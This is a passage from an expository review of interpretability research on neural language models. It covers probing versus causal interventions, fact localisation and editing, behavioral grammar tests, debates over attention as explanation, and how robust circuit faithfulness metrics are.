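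When the researchers ablated features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer, 13 to 27 percent of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and ablating random features changed 1 percent. Some of this difference is expected, since the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller, with shared features changing 12.2 percent of the answers and probe-only features changing 8.5 percent.

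Models differ in how much the information a probe can find affects their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could recover which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models it tested. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions involved had little influence on the words the model predicted.

A network can also contain information but answer as if it were missing. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a network that predicted word endings in Basque. The network's states largely contained the grammatical information it needed, even when it predicted the wrong ending. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a linear readout of a language model's activations gave the answer supported by the evidence more often than the model's own "yes" or "no" did.

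A network can also use information that probes recover poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count objects in an image. This type of network divides the image into patches, with one vector for each, and collects the answer in an extra summary vector. They used activation patching, copying vectors between images with different numbers of objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vector of one object could change the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such vectors only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these object vectors more than 90 percent of the time, but replacing them had no effect. The summary vector contained the count by the middle layers but began to control the answer only near the end.

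Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention gathers partial information from the objects in the middle layers and writes the total to the summary vector. By the final layers, the object vectors also contain the total, but the network no longer reads it from them. A researcher using only probes would have looked for the counting mechanism in the wrong place.

### Where a model stores a fact

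Interventions can locate information too, and the meaning of the location is then open to the same kind of doubt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of mediation analysis with three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
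2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation vector, at one layer and one word position.

The effect of that vector is

P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of the effect at this position came from MLPs, the small networks inside each transformer layer that process one position at a time. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its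 name.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" edits a model's weights to test whether facts are stored where causal tracing locates them. Its method, ROME, treats an MLP's weight matrix W as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a vector k, which represents the subject, gives a vector v, which represents what the model associates with that subject. ROME changes W so that k gives a new v, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. For example, an edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, which agreed with the average results of causal tracing.

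In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at the layers where its tracing effect is strong. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

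ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and measures of success, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when they made editing resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, but even then it explained only about 3 percent more of the variance.

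They do not dismiss tracing, which had helped to identify the last token of the subject as a good position for edits. They argue that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas an editor needs to know where a change to the weights will best alter the output. A model builds up information over many layers, so a change in one layer may override what the others contribute.

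Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing might show where a fact is stored without showing that it has to be stored there. They based this conjecture on evidence that a transformer's layers can be reordered with little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite other work in which reordering them did great damage. It is therefore still unexplained why edits succeed at so many layers. Many researchers had treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right location, but a successful edit is not enough to confirm this on its own.

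### Decodable categories in the brain

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the "decoder's dictum", the idea that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that researchers rarely know which information a classifier is using. For example, classifiers can decode the direction of motion better from V1 than from MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. The classifiers seem to rely on a bias in how V1 appears in scans, which has little to do with how its cells encode motion.

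Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for decodable information that also predicts what people do. They used two sets of brain scans, each from 15 people who looked at pictures of objects. At each location in the brain, they trained a linear classifier on the surrounding activity, for example to distinguish animate objects from inanimate ones. They then measured how far each picture's activity was from the classifier's boundary. If the brain uses similar information to decide, pictures far from the boundary should be easy to classify, and people should respond to them faster. The reaction times came from different people, 50 for each task.

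In the first set, the classifiers could tell animate from inanimate objects at 11,745 locations. Distance predicted reaction times to animate objects at 6,410 of these or similar locations, and to inanimate objects at none. In the second set, the classifiers could tell the two apart at 8,824 locations, and distance predicted reaction times to animate objects at 2,015 and to inanimate objects at none. The classifiers could tell faces from bodies at 10,661 locations, but distance predicted reaction times to faces at only 226 and to bodies at none.

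These results separate decodable information from information in a form that could guide behavior, but they do not show what the brain uses. Grootswagers and colleagues stress that the method is correlational and that an intervention would be the critical test. A missing correlation does not prove that information is irrelevant, because the brain may read it in another way or for another task. Averaging over people can also affect the results. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) analyzed each of 50 people separately and could decode reaction time and confidence from areas across the cortex. This makes the link to behavior look less localized, but it does not show that the brain uses the decoded information.

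### Exploration and monitoring

Even if all this is true, there are still good reasons to use probes. Ravichander and colleagues criticize them only as a way to find out what a model relies on for its task. Someone who plans to use a model's representations for another purpose benefits from knowing what information they contain, however the information got there. Probes also help researchers decide where to intervene. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating features chosen by their contribution to the probe's output, which includes how active they were, changed 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for features chosen only by how well they matched the probe's direction.

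For monitoring, it may not matter whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Someone who wants a warning when a model gives a false answer needs a probe that detects such answers reliably. The probe can even be most valuable when the answer does not reflect the information inside the model.

A probe used as a monitor has to work in new situations, and high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee that it will. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a model's activations while the model read a short list of sentences. A linear probe could recover the location of the disturbance even when the model reported it wrongly. However, the probe was sensitive to changes in the text and in the numbering of the sentences. Evidence that the model uses what a probe reads could give some reason to expect the probe to keep working, but testing the probe under changed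 conditions is a more direct check.

### Settling a particular case

Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses the subject's grammatical number, represented in layer 10 at "cabinet", to choose between "are" and "is". A probe should first recover the number in new sentences, including ones with attractors, and do better than it does on a control task. Erasing the number should then cause more agreement errors than removing equally many random directions, and leave unrelated predictions mostly intact.

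The most specific test is an interchange intervention that changes "plural" to "singular" in that layer, using sentences in which the subject and the last noun differ in number. If the model then switches from "are" to "is", it can use the information there, but further tests would be needed to show what it does with that information.

It is harder to show that a model does not use the number. If agreement persists after the erasure, the model may have another copy at a different position, a nonlinear encoding that the erasure missed, or later components that compensate for the loss. To rule these out, the researcher would have to erase the number everywhere the model could still access it and check with more powerful probes that it was gone.

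## Behavioral tests of grammar and evidence from inside the model

A researcher needs access to a model's activations, and some idea of where to look, to change the grammatical number the model has stored at "cabinet". Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, usually have neither. They choose sentences for which rival hypotheses about the mind make different predictions, then measure how people respond to see which hypothesis fits. Many of them now use the same method on language models.

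In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend behavioral tests of grammar. Linguists infer what speakers know about grammar from their judgments of sentences, without examining their brains, and Futrell and Mahowald argue that the same inference works for a network. A rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" gives wrong answers on some sentences, so a model that gets those sentences right is not following that rule.

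### Minimal pairs and surprisal

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on word frequency, length and plausibility as well as grammar. This complicates the obvious test of grammar, which is whether the model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the words are rarer.

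A minimal pair keeps these factors as equal as possible. Its two sentences differ in one respect, and only one of them is grammatical, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Everything before the verb is the same, so researchers can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" directly. They often express these as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

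surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05, their surprisals are 2.32 and 4.32 bits. The difference of 2 bits means "are" is four times as likely. The surprisals of a sentence's words add up to the surprisal of the whole sentence, which is 49 bits for the sentence about snails and 55 for the one about crustaceans. Surprisal also helps predict how long people take to read a word, so psycholinguists can compare models with human readers on the same sentences.

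"Are" and "is" are not equally common, and a model may favor one of them whatever the subject. To check for this, researchers combine singular and plural subjects with both verbs, which gives four sentences. Futrell and Mahowald show that on such sentences, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one after plural subjects. After singular subjects, it did so in 79 percent of cases, while people score 85 percent on the task. The same verb can also be compared after different subjects. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95 percent of cases. GPT-2 was therefore sensitive to the subject even in sentences where it preferred the wrong verb.

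### From agreement to large test suites

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues tested recurrent networks on subject-verb agreement. The networks did well when trained specifically to predict the number of the verb, but a network trained only to predict the next word made many more errors on sentences with attractors. The researchers concluded that training on next-word prediction was not enough.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) were more optimistic in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained recurrent language models in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. Some nouns and verbs often occur together, so a model might choose a verb partly by meaning. To reduce this effect, they also replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The models still usually chose the correct form. Meaning may still help a little, since the model that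 Giulianelli and colleagues corrected had been less accurate on nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones.

The title refers to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical but meaningless sentence that Noam Chomsky used in 1957. Chomsky argued that any statistical model would give it the same low probability as its words in reverse order. The nonsense tests show that this does not hold for neural language models, which can learn grammatical patterns that apply to word combinations they have never seen.

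The benchmark BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) extended the method far beyond agreement. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, which a program generates from templates. The models of the time handled agreement well but had trouble with some subtler phenomena, such as negative polarity items. These are words like "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student liked any teachers" is fine, but "The student liked any teachers" is not.

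Some parts of BLiMP require little grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study in which an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few words before it, did fairly well on some of them, though not as well as a neural model. Test designers can rule out such models by putting more words between the subject and the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that predicts the verb from only the previous three words cannot use "keys".

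Larger models generally do better on these tests. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested EleutherAI's Pythia models on 29 grammatical tasks. Average accuracy rose from 62 percent for the model with 14 million parameters to 89 percent for the one with 6.9 billion. Guessing would give 50 percent. Even the largest of these models is far weaker than today's commercial systems. Most of the evidence also concerns English, although researchers have built test suites for other languages.

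Researchers can make behavioral tests more informative by controlling a model's training data. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models on text in which every verb came right after its subject. Such text fits the rule "agree with the subject" and the rule "agree with the noun just before the verb" equally well. Given "The key to the cabinets", the models preferred to continue with "is". They had learned to make the verb agree with the subject, as people do, from data that did not favor that rule, which a test of an ordinary model could not have shown.

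### Asking a model for its judgment

A researcher could also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such answers with the probabilities models assign to text and found that the answers were generally a worse guide to what models had learned. To answer, a model has to interpret the question, apply it to a quoted sentence and output a judgment. A wrong answer may come from a failure at any of these steps, so it does not show that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

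Base models have only learned to predict text. Their surprisals distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but the models seem unable to give explicit judgments. Children, similarly, speak fluently long before they can judge whether a sentence is grammatical, as Lupyan (2025) points out in *Large language models have learned to use language*.

In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Murphy, Morosi and colleagues take wrong answers more seriously. They ask what a model can have learned about language if it answers that "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" is grammatical. They also cite a study that found that probabilities are an unreliable guide to a model's knowledge of syntax.

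In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald respond to the commentaries and discuss a prompt from earlier work by Murphy and colleagues. In the prompt, "glart" means both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing, and the model is asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure of the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that this answer might change if the verb assigned its subject and object differently from English "please". Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend single prompts as a test, however, and note that a model may use an entirely different system to discuss grammar than to produce ordinary text.

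Prompts are still the right way to test whether a model can discuss grammar. The probabilities it assigns to sentences are better evidence of whether it has learned a grammatical pattern, provided that the sentences are chosen to rule out other explanations such as word frequency.

### Agreement inside the model

A model that passes every behavioral test of agreement might use either of two procedures to complete "The keys to the cabinet". It might store the number of "keys" when it reads the word and carry it forward to the verb, or it might carry nothing forward and look back to the subject when it predicts the verb. If both procedures always give the right answer, researchers can't distinguish them by testing more sentences, but they can by intervening inside the model. If a researcher changes the stored number to singular while the model is reading "cabinet", a model that carries the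 number forward will switch to "is", while one that looks back will still produce "are".

Millière and Buckner make a similar point in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A model could pass a test because its training data contained the answers. They do not think memorization explains everything language models can do, but ruling it out does not show what the models do instead.

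In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent language model one unit at a time and found that two "number units" handled most of the information about grammatical number over long distances. Other units, which track sentence structure, partly control them. According to a follow-up study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activity of one such "syntax unit" followed the link between the main subject and its verb in many kinds of sentences. This signal could control when the number units store and release a number.

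Some researchers had suspected that recurrent networks get agreement right by using heuristics that ignore sentence structure. The syntax units are evidence against this, and they explain how the network might select the noun whose number it keeps. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the follow-up study made new and correct predictions about human performance, so an account of a network's mechanism can lead to new behavioral experiments.

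Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied larger pretrained models in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, using causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias. They found that the models used two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence, and relied on similar neurons for sentences with similar structures. An accuracy score would not have revealed the two mechanisms, because it measures agreement as a single ability. Larger models also did not always prefer the correct verb more strongly.

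Despite these results, some kinds of agreement may share machinery. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports shared units across types of agreement. However, two mechanisms can share some units and still connect them differently.

### Turning test items into interventions

These studies used different sentences and methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to let researchers test many intervention methods on the same grammatical material. They started with SyntaxGym, a collection of behavioral tests, one of which compares "The author near the senators is good" with the ungrammatical "The author near the senators are good". An interchange intervention needs two grammatical inputs with different continuations. CausalGym therefore pairs "The author near the senators", which takes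 "is", with "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". SyntaxGym's tests have fewer than 50 items each, so Arora and colleagues recombined parts of the items to generate hundreds of pairs.

Each intervention swaps the activations along a single direction, at one layer and one word. If the base input calls for "are" and the source input for "is", the effect is

effect = ln [ (P(are) / P(is) before) × (P(is) / P(are) after) ]

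For example, if "are" has a probability of 0.20 and "is" has 0.05 before the swap, and the swap reverses these values, the effect is ln(4 × 4), or about 2.77. If the swap changes neither probability, the effect is zero.

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the direction, including distributed alignment search, linear probes and the difference in means, which is the average activation for one class of inputs minus the average for the other. They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the correct outputs with arbitrary words, such as "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". The table shows average effects before and after adjusting for success on these control tasks.

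| Method | Effect, 1 billion parameters | Adjusted for control | Effect, 6.9 billion parameters | Adjusted for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Alignment search has by far the largest effects, but much of its advantage comes from being able to produce arbitrary outputs. It even found effects in an untrained network. After adjusting for this, probes did better than alignment search in all but the three smallest models. The probes learned their directions without any information about the models' outputs, yet swapping along these directions still changed the models' choices. This shows that the models use at least some of what a probe can decode on these tasks.

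The interventions also show how information moves through the model. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", "no" allows "any" to follow. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on copies of the model saved during training. At first the information went straight from "no" to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps appeared later, in distinct stages. A plot of the model's accuracy during training would show the improvement but would not reveal this change in method.

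### Shared mechanisms for questions and relative clauses

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes at the start of the clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Without a filler, as in "I know that the man liked", the sentence needs an object such as "him". Behavioral studies test whether a model predicts a gap after a filler and an object otherwise. Fillers and gaps also occur in relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). In many linguistic theories, these constructions share an underlying structure, but a model could pass the tests for all of them with a separate mechanism for each.

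In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models represent seven filler-gap constructions in a shared way. They used alignment search to learn a direction from some constructions, then swapped values along it in another. If the direction encodes "a filler still needs a gap" in general, the swap should make the model expect a gap in the new construction too. They also tried the directions on subject-verb agreement, which involves a similar distance but no gap, and on verbs with and without objects, which call for similar next words.

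In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on other filler-gap constructions than on either control, at every position tested. The models therefore seem to share some structure across the constructions. But transfer was weaker when the filler was a person ("who") in one sentence and a thing ("what") in the other, even within a single construction. This difference plays no role in the usual linguistic account. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also transferred only partly to two-clause sentences.

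Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rarer ones. Pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the man liked was the boy", are rare and benefited a great deal from directions learned on other constructions. However, topicalization ("The boy, the man liked") is also rare but benefited little, and directions learned on relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, transferred poorly to the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the rest. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions provide little evidence for separating the effects of frequency and similarity.

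*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) raises two objections to this study. The study's directions describe the combined state that passes from layer to layer, so different attention heads could have produced similar states in different constructions. Alignment search may also learn peculiarities of its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads and MLPs, which requires no training.

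The results supported a shared mechanism. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the same few heads in the middle layers mattered most across all seven constructions. They carried information from the filler to the verb, where the model has to predict whether an object follows. The pattern was different for a control task about capital cities with a similar distance between the relevant words. Strengthening the activations of the identified components also improved the models' scores on behavioral tests of grammar. Patching gave consistent results on sentences with new vocabulary, while the results of alignment search varied considerably.

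Kumon and Yanaka tested eight contexts that allow "any" and "ever", including negation, questions and conditionals, and found that the important model components differed from one context to another. Semanticists have tried to reduce such contexts to a single logical property, and an earlier study of a small recurrent model had concluded that the model used one. Kumon and Yanaka's results count against a unified mechanism of this kind in the models they tested, but they do not show that the linguistic theory is wrong, since people may process these words differently.

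Training data also had an effect. Embedded questions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a standard collection of English text. The effects of patching on embedded questions were close to their final level by training step 4,000, while the effects on pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. The finished model used the same mechanism for both constructions, so a shared mechanism does not mean that a model learned the constructions at the same time.

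### Questions for each kind of evidence

A mechanism, however, has no linguistic meaning on its own. A head that copies information from one position to another could serve many functions, and researchers connect it with filler-gap dependencies only because its effects match a contrast between sentences that linguists had already identified. Any flaw in the sentences used for an intervention, such as a subject that is always the first noun, can also affect the results. Futrell and Mahowald add that anyone explaining language in a brain or a model must use the concepts of linguistic theory or reinvent them.

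Behavioral tests can show whether a model follows a rule over a range of sentences, where it fails, and whether its errors resemble people's. With controlled training data, they can also show which rule a model learns when several would fit. They can rule out any procedure that predicts choices different from the model's. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out whether it stores a number or looks it up, or whether it handles seven constructions with one mechanism or a separate one for each. Even then, their answer covers only the models and sentences they tested.

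Neither kind of evidence settles which linguistic theory a model's success supports. In another commentary on the article, McCoy describes a neural network first trained on many artificial languages chosen to fit a formal theory of syllables. It could then learn new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. A network can therefore acquire the biases of a formal grammar without explicit rules. McCoy suggests that existing language models might have similar biases because of their architecture or the computer code in their training data.

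### What linguists conclude

Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models reveal things about language but do not replace linguistic theories. They treat the models as "model systems", useful to study despite their differences from people. They expect some similarity between models and brains because hard problems have few solutions, an argument Cao and Yamins made about vision. In their view, a concept such as "subject" can be real in the way beliefs are. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, and the concept of belief helps to predict what they do whether or not anything in their heads corresponds to each belief.

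The philosopher Raphaël Millière agrees with most of this but argues in a commentary, *Keeping it real*, that it sets too low a standard. Many statistical regularities are useful for prediction, whereas a linguistic theory traditionally describes a procedure for building and transforming structures. Millière proposes using causal abstraction to test whether a model carries out the procedure a theory describes. A match would support the theory as a good solution to a hard problem, while a mismatch may give linguists reason to reconsider the human case. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for these methods but doubt that they will often give a clear answer, because networks spread their computations over many parts and often only approximate a rule.

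In *Are language models models?*, Resnik argues that language models are good tools but not models of human cognition. Resnik assesses the claim that they are such models at each of Marr's levels, and finds it clearly false at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of the algorithm and problematic at the level of computation. Language consists of very different subproblems, so two systems that use it equally well may work very differently inside. Resnik imagines aliens who have learned a human language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists would still learn a lot from studying these aliens. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation, yet a scientist who knew only dolphins could study a shark and learn which parts of the dolphin's method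 are necessary for hunting.

Other critics object to the comparison with human learners. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal theories explain the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than language models do. Bolhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models useless for linguistics, partly because, unlike children, they need vast amounts of data. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point out in their commentary that deaf children without access to a sign language invent gesture systems with more structure than their families' gestures. These objections concern how people acquire language, so finding a grammatical mechanism in a trained model does not answer them.

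Linguists could still find uses for results such as the weaker transfer between "who" and "what". Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce a clean human rule imperfectly, or that the human category may itself be fuzzy. Psycholinguists know that people reuse a sentence's structure more readily when the new sentence shares words with the earlier one. An experiment could test whether changing a person to a thing weakens this effect in people, as it weakens transfer in the models.

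## When does an intervention give a faithful explanation?

Researchers use interventions to test which explanations are true of a network and which only look right. Two kinds of intervention on the same model can give different results, as Kumon and Yanaka found when they compared patching with alignment search. An intervention shows what happens when someone changes part of a network. To explain the network from that result, researchers have to choose what to replace, what to put in its place and how to score the outcome, and each choice can change the conclusion.

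### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A program trained to imitate human explanations will produce plausible text whether or not that text describes the model. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for example when a judge uses one to decide whether to trust a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

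An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Tests of faithfulness should therefore not depend on how good people think an explanation is or how well they perform with it.

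Researchers had no agreed definition of faithfulness, so they tested it by relying on assumptions, such as that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Someone can nearly always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call this way of judging methods unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and so always loses some information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

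### The dispute over attention

Many of the counterexamples came from an argument about attention. Recurrent networks of the time often had an attention layer, which gave each word a weight α and used the weights to average the network's states h:

summary = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The weights add up to 1. Researchers often displayed them as a heat map of the words responsible for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was only about 0.37 for a recurrent network, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word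 separately. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the network classified the review as negative with equal confidence. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible.

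In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights with values that the trained part of the network that computes them might never produce. Jain and Wallace's search also had a great deal of freedom, because it had to preserve only a single number, the prediction, and could adjust a separate weight for each of the 179 words in an average film review. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may be one explanation without being the only one.

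"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests that take the whole network into account. One test fixed all the attention weights at the same value. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention there and shuffling the weights could not show much. Another test trained a second network to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. It succeeded, but the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search.

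Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that could not see a word's context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ from the original. The original weights were clearly better than the alternative ones on two of the three other tasks. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though other weights can produce the same predictions. A heat map of the weights can be a useful clue, but it does not identify the only words that could have led to a prediction. The dispute also left open whether each later kind of intervention reveals a computation that the network performs or creates a new one.

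### Scoring the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this information to direct attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

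Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference F, which is the difference between the model's scores for the two names before it converts them to probabilities. F averages 3.56 for the full model M. To measure F for the circuit C, they replaced the output of every head outside C with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next.

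They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is faithful, but removing it leaves the model working and the explanation empty.
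- **Minimality** requires every head to matter. For each one, there should be a set of other heads such that, once they are gone, removing this head changes F noticeably.

The circuit met the last criterion, though removing some heads changed F by only about 1 percent of the model's logit difference. It seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the sets that would cause the largest mismatch between circuit and model, they found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. A simpler circuit was about as faithful but failed even the easier tests of completeness, so a high faithfulness score is not enough to choose between explanations.

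### Heads that compensate for removed ones

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. A small effect from an ablation therefore does not show that the removed part was unimportant, since it may have performed most of the task in the intact model.

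When part of a network is ablated, other parts sometimes make up for the loss. One suspected cause of this self-repair was dropout during training, which could teach a network to cope with missing parts. However, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that attention layers compensate for one another in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. It compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the drop in that score after ablating the head. If the drop is smaller than the contribution, the rest of the model has made up some of the loss. Many heads in later layers showed this pattern, although the repair was incomplete.

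### What the choice of ablation decides

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the evaluation of the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method. They replaced activations with values from a single other sentence instead of an average, removed connections instead of whole heads, or ablated at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specified. The original score was 87 percent, but some of these changes produced scores above 100 percent and others produced scores below zero. When they removed connections at specific words, which best matches how Wang and colleagues described the circuit, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model did.

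A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If researchers average first, the circuit recovers 2 / 2.25, or 89 percent, of the model's logit difference. If they divide first, the two sentences score 75 and 200 percent, for an average of 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores with the other order, and some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it behaves differently from the model on many sentences.

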